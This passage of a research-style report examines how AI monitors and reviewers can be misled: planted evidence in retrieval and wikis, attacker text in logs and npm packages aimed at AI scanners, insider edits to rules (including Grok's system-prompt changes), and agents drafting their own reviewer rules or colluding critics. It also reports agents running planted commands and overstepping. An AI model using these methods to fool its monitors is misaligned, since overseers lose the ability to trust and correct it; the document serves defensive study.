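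Even the largest collection gave only partial protection on another set of questions, where the strongest attack still succeeded 44% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested ten language models on the original questions and found all of them vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted best overall, but the seven attacks still succeeded against it 42% to 85% of the time. All ten models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

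### Judges of relevance

Some search systems add another judge, a language model that rates each passage's relevance to the question. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested GPT-4o in this role on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the passage is "dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer". They inserted random, unrelated sentences into relevant passages.

GPT-4o still gave the doctored passages a perfect score in 31% to 56% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted and how much of it there was. It gave a 2 or better in more than 94%. Tamber and Lin also count these as successes for the attacker, on a looser standard, but a 2 seems defensible because their scale defines it as a passage whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fits the doctored passages well. The perfect scores are harder to defend, and GPT-4o also gave them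 to 41% of passages with a potentially hateful sentence inserted, compared with 63% of passages with ordinary sentences of similar length.

Tamber and Lin tried a stricter prompt that told GPT-4o to give a 0 for irrelevant harmful content and never to give a 3 to a passage containing unrelated text. The share of passages with random insertions that received perfect scores fell from about 42% to about 10%. But the model's ratings also moved further from those of human assessors, with the average gap growing from 0.56 to 0.64 points on one set of questions and from 0.46 to 0.56 on another.

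Filters can also flag legitimate passages. Tamber and Lin trained one to recognise passages with potentially hateful insertions. It wrongly flagged less than 2% of legitimate passages in most collections, but 12.6% in one drawn from financial discussions, perhaps because people there write informally and sometimes coarsely. If one passage in a thousand were planted, a filter with that higher error rate would flag about 126 legitimate passages for every planted one it could catch. A monitor that discarded every flagged passage might lose an informal note in which an engineer really did approve a change.

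Even a perfect judge of relevance would let well-made planted evidence through. A forged approval for the backup change is highly relevant to whether anyone approved it. Catching the forgery would require checking whether the document is true, which relevance scores don't measure.

### What agreement between sources is worth

An obvious way to check whether a document is true is to look for others that agree with it. Suppose that a monitor consults three sources on a yes-or-no question, and each is false with probability 10%, independently of the others. The majority is false if exactly two sources are false or if all three are:

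3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three copied the same page, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Two copies among three sources are enough to lose the benefit. If two sources copied one page and the third is independent, the two copies always form the majority, which is again wrong 10% of the time. Adding more copies doesn't help. The majority of nine independent sources would be wrong only about 0.09% of the time, but with nine copies it would still be wrong 10% of the time.

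These figures hold only if the sources' errors are honest. An attacker who controls two of the three sources can decide the majority every time. As with the approval note in the backup case, how far the documents can be trusted depends on who could have written them. Identical copies are easy to spot, but a language model can produce nine accounts of the same false story with almost no phrases in common.

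### Reading each passage separately

When a model reads all its evidence at once, one planted passage can also change how it interprets everything else, for example by claiming that the other sources are out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question from each passage (or small group of passages) separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The system then combines the answers.

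For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote among the passages it reads. Suppose it reads ten, and an attacker can replace the two lowest-ranked honest passages with planted ones. If six of the eight remaining honest passages support answer A and two support answer B, A leads by four votes. The attacker can add at most two votes to B, so A wins whatever the planted passages contain. If the honest votes split five to three, A leads by only two, and the attacker can force a tie. In general, the result is safe if the leader's margin among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number of planted ones.

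RobustRAG's guarantee is mathematical, so it holds even against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords and keeps only those that appear in enough of the separate answers.

With the small model Mistral 7B and one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions. It answered 81% correctly without an attack. For short free-text answers, the guarantee covered up to 38% of questions. An ordinary system offers no guarantee, but RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long to run. It usually lost little accuracy on short answers, though it did worse on longer texts. In the free-text tests, it could not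 guarantee any correct answers once half the passages were planted.

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, attacks usually exceeded that limit by filling most of the five places. RobustRAG then gave the attacker's chosen answer 23% to 31% of the time, which was still much better than no defence. TrustRAG, which combines a filter with other safeguards, gave it 3% to 6% of the time. Part of its filter looks for suspiciously similar passages, and He and colleagues tested this part against their more varied planted texts. Flipped verdicts fell from 42.4% to 26.0% for DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% for InFact. But each agent still reached a wrong verdict about 47% of the time, because many of the verdicts that no longer flipped came out as "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

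Voting also suits some questions better than others. Xiang and colleagues tested questions that a single passage could answer and left those that require combining passages to future work. Code review often requires combining passages. To approve the backup change, a monitor has to connect the specification with the ticket and with some evidence that the promised weekly job exists. Voting can even do harm, because one log entry recording a failed backup should outweigh nine pages describing how reliable the backups are.

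### A company's wiki

A company's internal wiki looks much safer than the web. Outsiders usually can't post to it, and the company knows who has an account and can require approval for changes to important pages. The attackers in these experiments, by contrast, could add whatever they liked.

A wiki's small size can also make it easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues' attacks worked best when a search found only one correct passage, and many internal questions will have one relevant page or none. For example, the wiki might contain a single page on how often to compare backups, last edited two years ago. A saboteur might need to plant only one recent page presented as its replacement, rather than eight texts among 823 documents.

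The monitored agent may also be one of the wiki's main authors, since writing documentation is an obvious job to give it. Suppose that people have written two pages about the backups and the agent has written three. A monitor that takes a majority vote across all five will accept the agent's account whenever the agent's pages agree. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't help, because the agent's pages are in the majority. Counting one vote per author instead of one per page would be better, but the monitor would then need a reliable record of who wrote what.

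This can happen even when the agent is honest. An overeager agent that wrongly believes the storage team agreed to weekly comparison might note that on the wiki to be helpful. When it proposes the change a week later, the monitor searches the wiki and finds apparent confirmation. The proposal and the page both come from the agent's mistaken belief, so they count as one source, like the copied pages in the calculation above.

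A company can prevent the simplest version of this by having the monitor search a copy of the wiki saved before the agent started the task. But the monitor would then miss genuine updates made since, and it would still count pages the agent wrote during earlier tasks as evidence.

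## AI tools that read logs and code supplied by attackers

Logging software copies in text from elsewhere, even though a log seems harder to fake than a wiki page because software writes it automatically as events happen. When someone fails to log in to a website, for example, the log might record the time, the result and the username. The website's software determines the time and the result, but the person types the username, which could be a whole sentence.

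A log therefore contains text supplied by outsiders as well as text generated by the system. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other fields that a visitor can choose, including the web address requested, the text identifying the browser, and the contents of a submitted form. Error messages often contain such text too, since developers want to see the input that caused the failure. An outsider can get words into these records without breaking into anything. Security logs are especially exposed because they are meant to record what attackers do.

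As with the output of an agent's own program, an accurate log of a visitor's words doesn't show that the words are true. Even a log that reveals every later alteration would preserve any false statements the visitor made.

Code also mixes instructions for the computer with text that has no effect on the program, such as comments and unused text. AI tools now read both logs and code to find attacks, so attackers have a reason to include text aimed at those tools. The evidence comes from IT and security tools, not from monitors that judge other AI systems.

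### False diagnoses in system logs

Some IT departments use AI agents to diagnose and repair faults. An alert, such as one for a burst of failed page requests, starts the agent. It reads the system's telemetry, which consists of logs, performance measurements and traces that follow a request from one program to the next. It then decides on a cause and either recommends a repair or carries it out.

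Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could influence the repair without special access or inside knowledge. The study appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers ran two agent designs, with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1, on each of three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site.

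They tried to cause three kinds of harmful repair: installing software from a malicious source, returning a program to an old version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. Five runs of each combination made 180 trials.

The agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of cases, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. The hotel site, where outsiders could get text into only one kind of telemetry, had the lowest rate of any site, at 82%.

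A trial counted as a successful attack if the agent proposed the repair, so an engineer who had to approve it might still have refused. However, the agents often added accurate details about the system to the false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to the engineer.

In a separate test, standard prompt injections failed every time, and the agents recognised over half of them as malicious. The successful texts worked more like planted evidence, and three tools designed to detect prompt injection caught at most 15% of them.

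Both models in that study are now old. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models, some of them newer, as assistants that read cloud logs and could run commands. Shah planted 32 texts in realistic logs and ran each model on each text five times. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86% of runs, GPT-4o in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. (The test software intercepted the commands, so nothing actually ran.)

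Sonnet never issued the attacker's intended command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19% of runs with planted text. It did so in none of the 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Opus issued dangerous commands at about the same rate with planted text (16%) as without it (18%), which suggests that these commands had little to do with the attack.

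Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of runs on harmless logs, some of which described repairs that people had already finished. A model that treats a log as a to-do list is dangerous even when nobody is attacking it.

### Replacing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, based on the idea that an agent repairing a fault rarely needs to know exactly what a visitor typed.

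Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield explores the application, submits a unique marker through every input it can find, and then searches the telemetry for that marker. Outsiders can write to any field that contains it. A language model helps produce a template for each type of entry with such fields, and the template labels them as untrusted. The social network needed 84 templates, the hotel site 12 and the shop 132.

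When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of the labelled fields with neutral names such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell that one username was involved in forty errors. Human investigators keep access to the original log.

When the researchers repeated their attacks against agents protected by AIOpsShield, none succeeded. AIOpsShield did much better than the detectors because it doesn't have to decide whether text looks malicious. But the test was partly circular. AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields with the same exploring software that the attack used to reach them, so the test was unlikely to reveal an input that this software misses. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders know their own application and can add missing inputs by hand, while an outsider has to guess.

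The defence also seemed to have little effect on the agent's performance. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, with three runs each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These tasks were a lenient test of the defence, though. All 12 involved either a wrongly configured network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depended on what visitors had typed. On five tasks, the agent failed every run with or without the defence, so those tasks couldn't show whether the defence made it perform worse. Some real faults depend on visitors' input. If a booking form crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, an agent that sees only "User#12" will have trouble working out why.

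Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can miss an input during setup and that some log entries may be too irregular for any template. The automatically written templates may also contain errors, so the researchers recommend that a person check them. They also acknowledge that the defence doesn't stop an attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools or with another source of its information.

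That last gap matters most for AI oversight. A website visitor controls only a few fields in a log, but a monitored agent chooses the commands, names the files and writes programs whose output is logged. If the defence treated all of this as untrusted, it would hide the text that the monitor has to judge, leaving little more than times, error codes and a list of placeholders. The monitor could still use the method for text from outsiders, such as customer names in the logs of a system that the agent maintains.

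### Packages that address AI scanners

Programmers build software largely from packages that other people have published. JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from npm, a public registry where anyone can publish. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei et al., 2026) reports that GitHub's database listed 7,197 advisories about malicious software in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Security companies increasingly use language models to scan packages because they can identify the purpose of unfamiliar code.

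In December 2025, the security company Koi described an npm package that posed as an extension to a popular code-checking tool. When installed, it collected the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. It also contained a sentence assuring AI readers that the code was legitimate. The program never used this sentence, so its only plausible purpose was to influence a scanner.

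There is no evidence that the text fooled any tool, and Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of it. A simpler explanation for the survival of the package, which had nearly 17,000 downloads, is that npm never removed it after security researchers identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. The vulnerability databases listed only that version, so people who installed later ones got no warning.

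*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a June 2026 package from Shai-Hulud, a malware campaign that had already compromised more than a thousand npm packages. A file in the package began with text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse it. The attack could succeed without the scanner judging the package safe, as long as the scanning system treated the lack of an answer as a pass.

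Cohen's team at the security company JFrog gave the file to several models, and some refused, though whether one of them did depended on how the researchers accessed it. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and recognised the malware. Cohen reports that the models that refused had often started to identify it before a separate safety filter cut off the answer. These tests show that the text can cause a refusal, but not that any company's scanner let the package through as a result.

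When an AI scanner refuses to analyze a file, the scanning system should record "no result" and send the file to a person or another kind of check. Cohen notes that ordinary software rules could have caught this package without any AI, because it ran disguised code during installation. Systems that monitor AI agents need to handle refusals the same way, or an agent could get its work approved by including something the monitor won't discuss.

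Both Koi and Cohen treat text addressed to a scanner as a warning sign in itself. How strong a sign it is depends on how often honest packages contain such text, for example because they test security tools. Suppose that one new package in 1,000 is malicious, and that such text appears in 2% of malicious packages and 0.01% of legitimate ones. Out of a million packages, 20 malicious ones and about 100 legitimate ones would contain it. The probability that a package with such text is malicious would then be

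20 / (20 + 100) ≈ 17%.

With these invented numbers, the clue raises the probability of malware from 0.1% to 17%, but five out of six packages that contain it are still harmless. That would justify a closer look but not automatic deletion. The absence of such text would be almost no evidence that a package is safe, since 98% of the malicious packages don't contain it either.

### Whether to show a monitor untrusted text

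Removing text addressed to a scanner would also remove this clue. In general, filtering out text that could sway a monitor also prevents the monitor from evaluating that text.

How much information a monitor needs depends on what it has to decide. Anthropic's permission reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, which is often enough because the danger is visible in the command. For example, sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever the agent read beforehand. The original version of the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

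Anthropic also found that the reviewer got worse at catching overstepping when it saw the agent's prose and tool output. Removing the user's messages made the reviewer miss fewer dangerous actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A package scanner can't use Anthropic's approach of withholding material from the reviewer, because the possible attacker wrote everything the scanner has to judge.

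#### Removing part of the text

A compromise is to remove only the suspicious text. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested this on AI assistants for security teams. In one task, four models rated how serious an incident was from evidence that contained planted text, and their error rates ranged from 27% to 56%. Removing the suspicious text raised every model's error rate, to between 41% and 73%.

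Those figures include incidents that a model would have misjudged anyway, but the pattern was the same when the researchers counted only incidents the model had rated correctly before they added the planted text. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares think the filter removed useful context without correcting the model's judgment.

In another task, the assistants had to list the web addresses and other traces that would help a security team find the attacker elsewhere. With a broad filter, they found only 51% to 75% of these traces, because such a filter removes suspicious web addresses. With a version that set possible traces aside before filtering, they found 94% to 98%.

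Dai and Guerra-Manzanares got much better severity ratings by adding fixed rules, such as a minimum rating for certain signs of a break-in. With these rules alone, errors fell to between 8% and 17%. But they wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of incident in their tests, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar incidents.

Removing text can also help, especially if the text is irrelevant. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who work with the security company Socket, built a tool that prepares JavaScript files for AI scanners. It decodes disguised code, keeps the parts that could affect sensitive operations such as sending data, and shortens long names and strings. On 512 large files, it reduced scanners' miss rate for malware by up to 18.6 percentage points.

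Part of that gain probably came from making files small enough to read. The scanners could analyse 69% to 86% of the files before this preparation and 99% to 100% afterwards. The tool also lowered the total cost of analysis by about a third. An attacker can still try to make harmful code look irrelevant, but the code must still be able to do harm, and the tool can look for that ability, which is a more reliable sign than suspicious wording.

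#### Quoting

Another option is to show the model everything but mark the untrusted text as quoted evidence. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o mini, using synthetic security logs and four kinds of planted text. They put tags around each field and told the model the contents were untrusted data. In two other versions, they also filtered out suspicious keywords or limited the model to a fixed set of answers. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, averaged over the four kinds.

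| Treatment of the log | Classifying the event | Summarising it | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Quoting | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Quoting and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Quoting and fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Quoting helped and had almost no downside. But the averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, and an attacker would choose one that works more often. The most effective kind still distorted 75% of summaries when the researchers used quoting alone.

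A model that can only output "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" can't repeat an attacker's words, but it can still output the wrong label.

GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so these rates are probably too high for current models. Older results can be badly misleading. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier studies, which predicted that the crudest planted text would succeed 92% of the time in unprotected classification, but it never succeeded against the real model.

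#### Summarising

To keep the attacker's exact words away from the monitor, a company could have one model summarise untrusted material and show the monitor only the summary. But in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, summarising was the most vulnerable of the three tasks under every treatment. Distorted summaries often omitted the attack or played it down without explicitly stating anything false, so the monitor would have nothing obvious to check.

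Dai and Guerra-Manzanares got a different result with larger and mostly newer models. Without any defence, 8% to 23% of summaries failed, a much lower rate than for severity ratings. However, a summary could pass with only half of the key points, so one that passed could easily leave out the line of code that a monitor has to check for sabotage.

A summary also hides where each statement came from. If it attributes the errors to an upgrade, the monitor can't tell whether that explanation came from the system's measurements or from text a visitor typed. Linking each statement to its original field would help, but the monitor would then have to read some of the untrusted text to check a statement.

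#### Using a separate model

A separate model can read the untrusted text without being able to act on it. Shah's experiment shows how much this can help against harmful commands. When the instructions told the assistants to report their findings and not carry out repairs, seven of the eight models issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of runs, but Llama still did so in 30%. Shah therefore recommends removing the tools themselves, so that the model has no means of running a planted command.

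This protects a monitor much less, because the harm comes from its verdict. If the monitor approves a sabotaged backup program, the backups can be lost even though the monitor had no access to them.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested defences for AI tools that give verdicts. They took four systems that check code for security flaws and used misleading comments to try to make them accept flawed code. A single, unrevised comment changed at most 17% of correct verdicts, but an attacker who could keep revising the comments changed more than 90% in every system.

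Telling the systems to distrust comments left the attacker's success rate above 90% in three of the four. The researchers then had each system first analyse the code without comments, in a separate run, and consider that analysis when it saw the full version. This reduced the success rate to zero in one system and to about 50% in two others. The rate stayed at 96% in the fourth, where several AI agents debate the verdict, since analysing the code without comments helps little if the same comment can cause a later step to overturn the result.

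The best results came from a separate model that filtered out any comment it couldn't verify against the code. Fewer than 3% of the misleading comments got past it. That test was easier than the others, though, because the attacker couldn't revise the comments in response to the filter.

Such a filter will also remove honest comments. For example, a programmer might correctly note that another program has already checked a value, but the filter can't confirm this if it has access only to the code under review. Removing all comments would be simpler, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected that option because earlier research found that comments help models detect flaws.

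Their guiding principle is that a claim nobody can check should not outweigh evidence of a flaw. A company could apply this when combining the monitors' verdicts. One monitor would judge the backup change from the code and from records that the agent couldn't influence. A second would read the agent's comments, the ticket and the raw logs, and could raise the suspicion score but never lower it. An attacker would then gain nothing by arguing for approval in those sources, and any text addressed to the monitor could still raise suspicion.

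This arrangement would cause more false alarms. An honest explanation couldn't clear a change until someone had verified it, and an outsider could hold up legitimate work by planting alarming text in a log. The arrangement also depends on knowing which records the agent couldn't influence.

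## Insiders who change the written rules

A monitor with accurate records can still reach the wrong verdict if someone has changed the rules it applies to them. In the backup case, an insider with editing rights could have added the specification's paragraph on weekly comparison the day before, and the monitor would have treated it as company policy. The best-documented edits of this kind changed a chatbot's instructions, not a monitor's.

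### Classifiers that read the policy

A safety classifier is a model that sorts content by whether a policy allows or forbids it. Older classifiers learn to do this from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to the policy, not from the policy itself. If the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that judge content against a policy the developer supplies each time. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the content before giving its conclusion. A video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the same afternoon without retraining the model. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and often releases a new model under strict rules that it adjusts as it learns where the risks are.

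This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate than safety reasoning.

Newer models apply the same method to agents' actions. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a policy of up to 100 rules and a record of what an agent did, then list the rules the agent broke. In one example, the same request, agent command and result receive different verdicts under different policies. Small differences in a rule's wording can also change the verdict. An agent that tries something and fails has broken a rule against attempting it, but not a rule against completing it.

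Anyone who can edit the policy can change every later verdict. Feng and colleagues mark the agent's record as untrusted but put the policy among the model's trusted instructions, so the model has no defence against an insider who edits the policy.

Edits don't always work as intended, though. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a similar model, warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will judge by it. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on listing every rule that a conversation broke, under policies averaging about 20 rules. The best, GPT-5.5, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others. This standard is strict, since missing one rule counts as a failure. Still, neither a saboteur nor an honest editor who adds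 an exception can be certain that the monitor will apply it.

### Two edits to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers questions publicly on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. In 2025, xAI said that two changes to that prompt had been made without approval.

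In February, Grok's prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). eWeek reported that a user found the line by asking Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and telling it to print its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help.

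xAI reverted the edit once users pointed it out. News reports call it brief, and the version of Grok involved had come out only the week before. Babuschkin's view was that the system was working as it should, and he was glad that the company kept its prompts open. Nolan's report mentions no promise of new safeguards.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account on X, according to a statement from xAI that VentureBeat reproduced. xAI said only that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The topic was "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, and Grok raised it in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service.

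Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about white farmers. She told Newsday (2025) that somebody had clearly written the response into the system, because chatbots' answers usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the replies continued for a few hours. xAI published its explanation late the next day.

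xAI admitted that the edit had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It didn't say who had made the change or how that person had got around the review.

Grok was a public chatbot, so people saw its strange answers and complained within hours. If someone edits a monitor's rules to make it more lenient, the only symptom is missing alarms, which nobody outside the company would see. The February edit is the closer parallel because it told Grok to leave evidence out. Users identified that edit only because someone thought to ask for the instructions.

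### A false record and an altered rule

A forged ticket for the backup change affects only the monitor's verdict on that change. The monitor will still flag the next proposal to switch off a comparison step without a ticket, and a person who compares the two verdicts may ask why they differ. If an insider alters the specification instead, the monitor approves every change of that kind, including those from honest engineers who read the new paragraph and believed it, so comparing the verdicts with one another reveals nothing.

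Some other checks fail for the same reason. A second monitor that reads the same specification will agree with the first. The monitor's written reasoning will look sound because it correctly applies the paragraph it cites. In Claude Code, the agent and its reviewer read the same file of project instructions, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, so one edit can change both what the agent does and whether the reviewer objects.

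Comparing new verdicts with those from before the edit could expose it, but this is hard if the edit is narrow. Take a monitor that raises 100 alarms a week on average, two of them about backups. An edit that silences those two lowers the average to 98. If alarms arrive independently, the weekly total has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100) by chance alone. After n weeks, the shortfall is 2n alarms and the standard deviation is about 10√n, so the shortfall reaches two standard deviations when

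2n = 2 × 10√n, which gives n = 100 weeks.

Counting the backup alarms separately works much faster. Three weeks without any such alarms would happen by chance only about 0.25% of the time. But a company that tracked 50 categories of this size would see at least one false warning in about 12% of three-week periods. Even when the absence of alarms isn't due to chance, it may have an innocent cause, such as engineers learning the rule.

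A saboteur who alters a rule risks discovery, because the change stays in a document that other people read. But once someone finds it, the company has much more to repair than after a forged ticket, because every verdict since the edit is suspect.

### Controls on editing the rules

Requiring a second person's approval stops an employee who acts alone, even a well-meaning one like the employee in February, if software enforces the requirement. It doesn't stop an insider who can get around the process, as someone did in May, or a manager with authority over the rules. In July 2025, xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The company was entitled to make that decision, but a manager who wanted to weaken a monitor could use the same authority.

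The second person also has to foresee what an edit will do. That same month, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, and xAI experimented with Grok's instructions to find the cause. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed three passages. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging, which few reviewers would have thought dangerous.

People examine some requests more carefully than others. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Rule changes are rarer than permission requests and look more important, so people may examine them with something closer to the care they give plans. However, users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

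Version history records who changed what and when. It deters an insider who expects to be around to answer questions, and the company can use it to identify which verdicts to re-examine. It won't deter someone who is leaving next week or using a colleague's account. An administrator might also rewrite the history, unless something like a cryptographic signature protects it.

The history may also cover a different text from the one the monitor reads. xAI traced the July episode to an update elsewhere in its code that added old, abandoned instructions to what Grok read, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours, less than two months after xAI had promised stricter checks. xAI attributed the episode to a faulty update rather than a rogue employee, but an insider with access to such code could do the same thing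 deliberately. A company can guard against this by saving, with each verdict, the full text of the rules the monitor received.

Publishing prompts stops an insider whose edit outsiders would recognise as wrong, as they did in February, but not one whose edit looks routine or never reaches the published copy. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed in July was missing from the history of its published prompts, which the company updated by hand. Publication also doesn't prevent a bad edit that the company wants. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" days before the antisemitic posts.

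A company may have good reason to keep a monitor's rules private, because a dishonest agent could learn from them what the monitor overlooks. OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's reviewer, but business customers can replace the section specific to their organisation. A company could compromise by showing the rules to all its staff, though far fewer people would read them than read Grok's prompt.

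The remaining control is a fixed set of test cases with known correct verdicts, which the company reruns after every edit. This catches an insider whose edit is broad or clumsy. If an edit changes the verdict on 1% of possible cases, the chance that 500 randomly chosen tests all miss it is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If an edit to the rules changes only 0.1% of verdicts, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 tests will detect it. An insider who has read the tests can write an exception that avoids every one of them, so someone else should write the tests and keep them private.

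Test results will also be noisy, because even GPT-5.5 often misapplied rules in Zhang and colleagues' SafePyramid test. A company would need to run each case several times under the old and new rules and compare the results. It could do the same with real past work and have a person read every case whose verdict changed. That would catch an exception that permits something engineers have often tried, but not one that permits a kind of sabotage nobody has attempted yet.

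### When an agent writes the rules

Companies already let agents help write the rules that govern them. Claude Code has a command that drafts settings for the reviewer that checks its actions. According to Anthropic, when the command runs, Claude Code reads the project's files and existing settings, along with the internet hosts, storage locations and names of commands it ran in recent sessions. It then proposes which destinations the reviewer should trust, and sometimes proposes new rules. If the reviewer has blocked several actions and the user hasn't described any trusted infrastructure, Claude Code offers to run the command.

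There is a good case for this, since repeated blocks often mean only that the reviewer doesn't know which servers belong to the company. But the rules people write for themselves can be very loose. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any or nearly any command.

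But the draft partly reflects the agent's own habits. If an overeager agent has spent weeks copying files to an unapproved server, the draft could list that server as part of the company's normal infrastructure. The user has to accept or discard the whole draft and can adjust single entries only after accepting it, so they could easily accept one bad entry in a long, mostly sensible list.

Anthropic restricts what the agent can change without the user. The reviewer ignores its dedicated settings if they are in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissive rules. Anthropic's guide to permission modes also lists protected files, including Claude Code's own settings. In auto mode, an agent's edits to these files normally go to the reviewer even if the user has approved such edits in advance. A company can set some rules that no exception overrides,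 but a developer's personal exception can override its other rules, which Anthropic acknowledges are not a hard boundary.

The ordinary controls are weaker when an AI agent edits the rules. An agent can propose edits faster than a second person can read them, and the version history may show only the employee whose account it used. An agent that also maintains the test cases might update them to match its new rules, perhaps because it treats that as part of its task. The risk grows if agents have the same permissions as staff.

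A company could forbid agents from writing the rules for judging their own work and have a different agent draft them. But if both agents run on the same model, they may share the same blind spots. The company could also sort edits by their effect, rerunning stored cases under the old and new rules and requiring a person's approval whenever the new rules allow something the old ones flagged.

Checking how an edit changes the monitor's verdicts is safer than checking its wording, because an exception can read like a restriction. Some of the exceptions in Zhang and colleagues' SafePyramid policies waived one requirement while imposing another. Edits that only make the monitor stricter would need some scrutiny too, since frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore it.

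Small edits can also add up. If each of 20 edits makes the monitor let through 0.5% of the cases it still flags, a person may see little reason to object to any of them. Together, they make it let through about 9.5% of the cases it originally flagged. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last version that a person reviewed in full, not with the version before the latest edit.

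## Critics swayed by what they know about the system they judge

Even with sound rules and accurate records, a critic can give the wrong grade because of information it has about the system whose work it is grading. That information often comes from a background file, such as the system's track record or a stored memory of earlier interactions with it.

A monitor estimating the chance of sabotage should consider any record of past sabotage in the agent's background files. But a critic marking twenty maths answers can check whether they are right, so the agent's history should not affect its marks. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that it sometimes does. All of them took place in test environments, and most tested critics rather than monitors.

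### Three explanations for one lenient grade

Suppose a critic gives the backup change nine out of ten and calls the removal of the comparison step a sensible simplification. The critic might be colluding with the agent, shielding it despite knowing that the change is harmful. The two might instead share a bias if they run on the same model, since the reasoning that led the agent to drop the step may also persuade the critic, and neither notices the danger. Or a third party might have manipulated the critic. An engineer who wants the change approved could have added a claim to the agent's background file that its last 200 backup changes caused no trouble.

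The critic could write an identical verdict in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Correcting the background file would fix only the manipulated grade. Replacing the critic with a different model might remove the shared bias, but would stop collusion only if the new model had no reason to collude.

A company can investigate a critic's grade by running the critic again with one thing changed. If the grade falls when the background file is removed, the file influenced the grade, although it may still have been written honestly. If a different model gives a lower grade, the original critic may have been biased or colluding, or the two models may just disagree.

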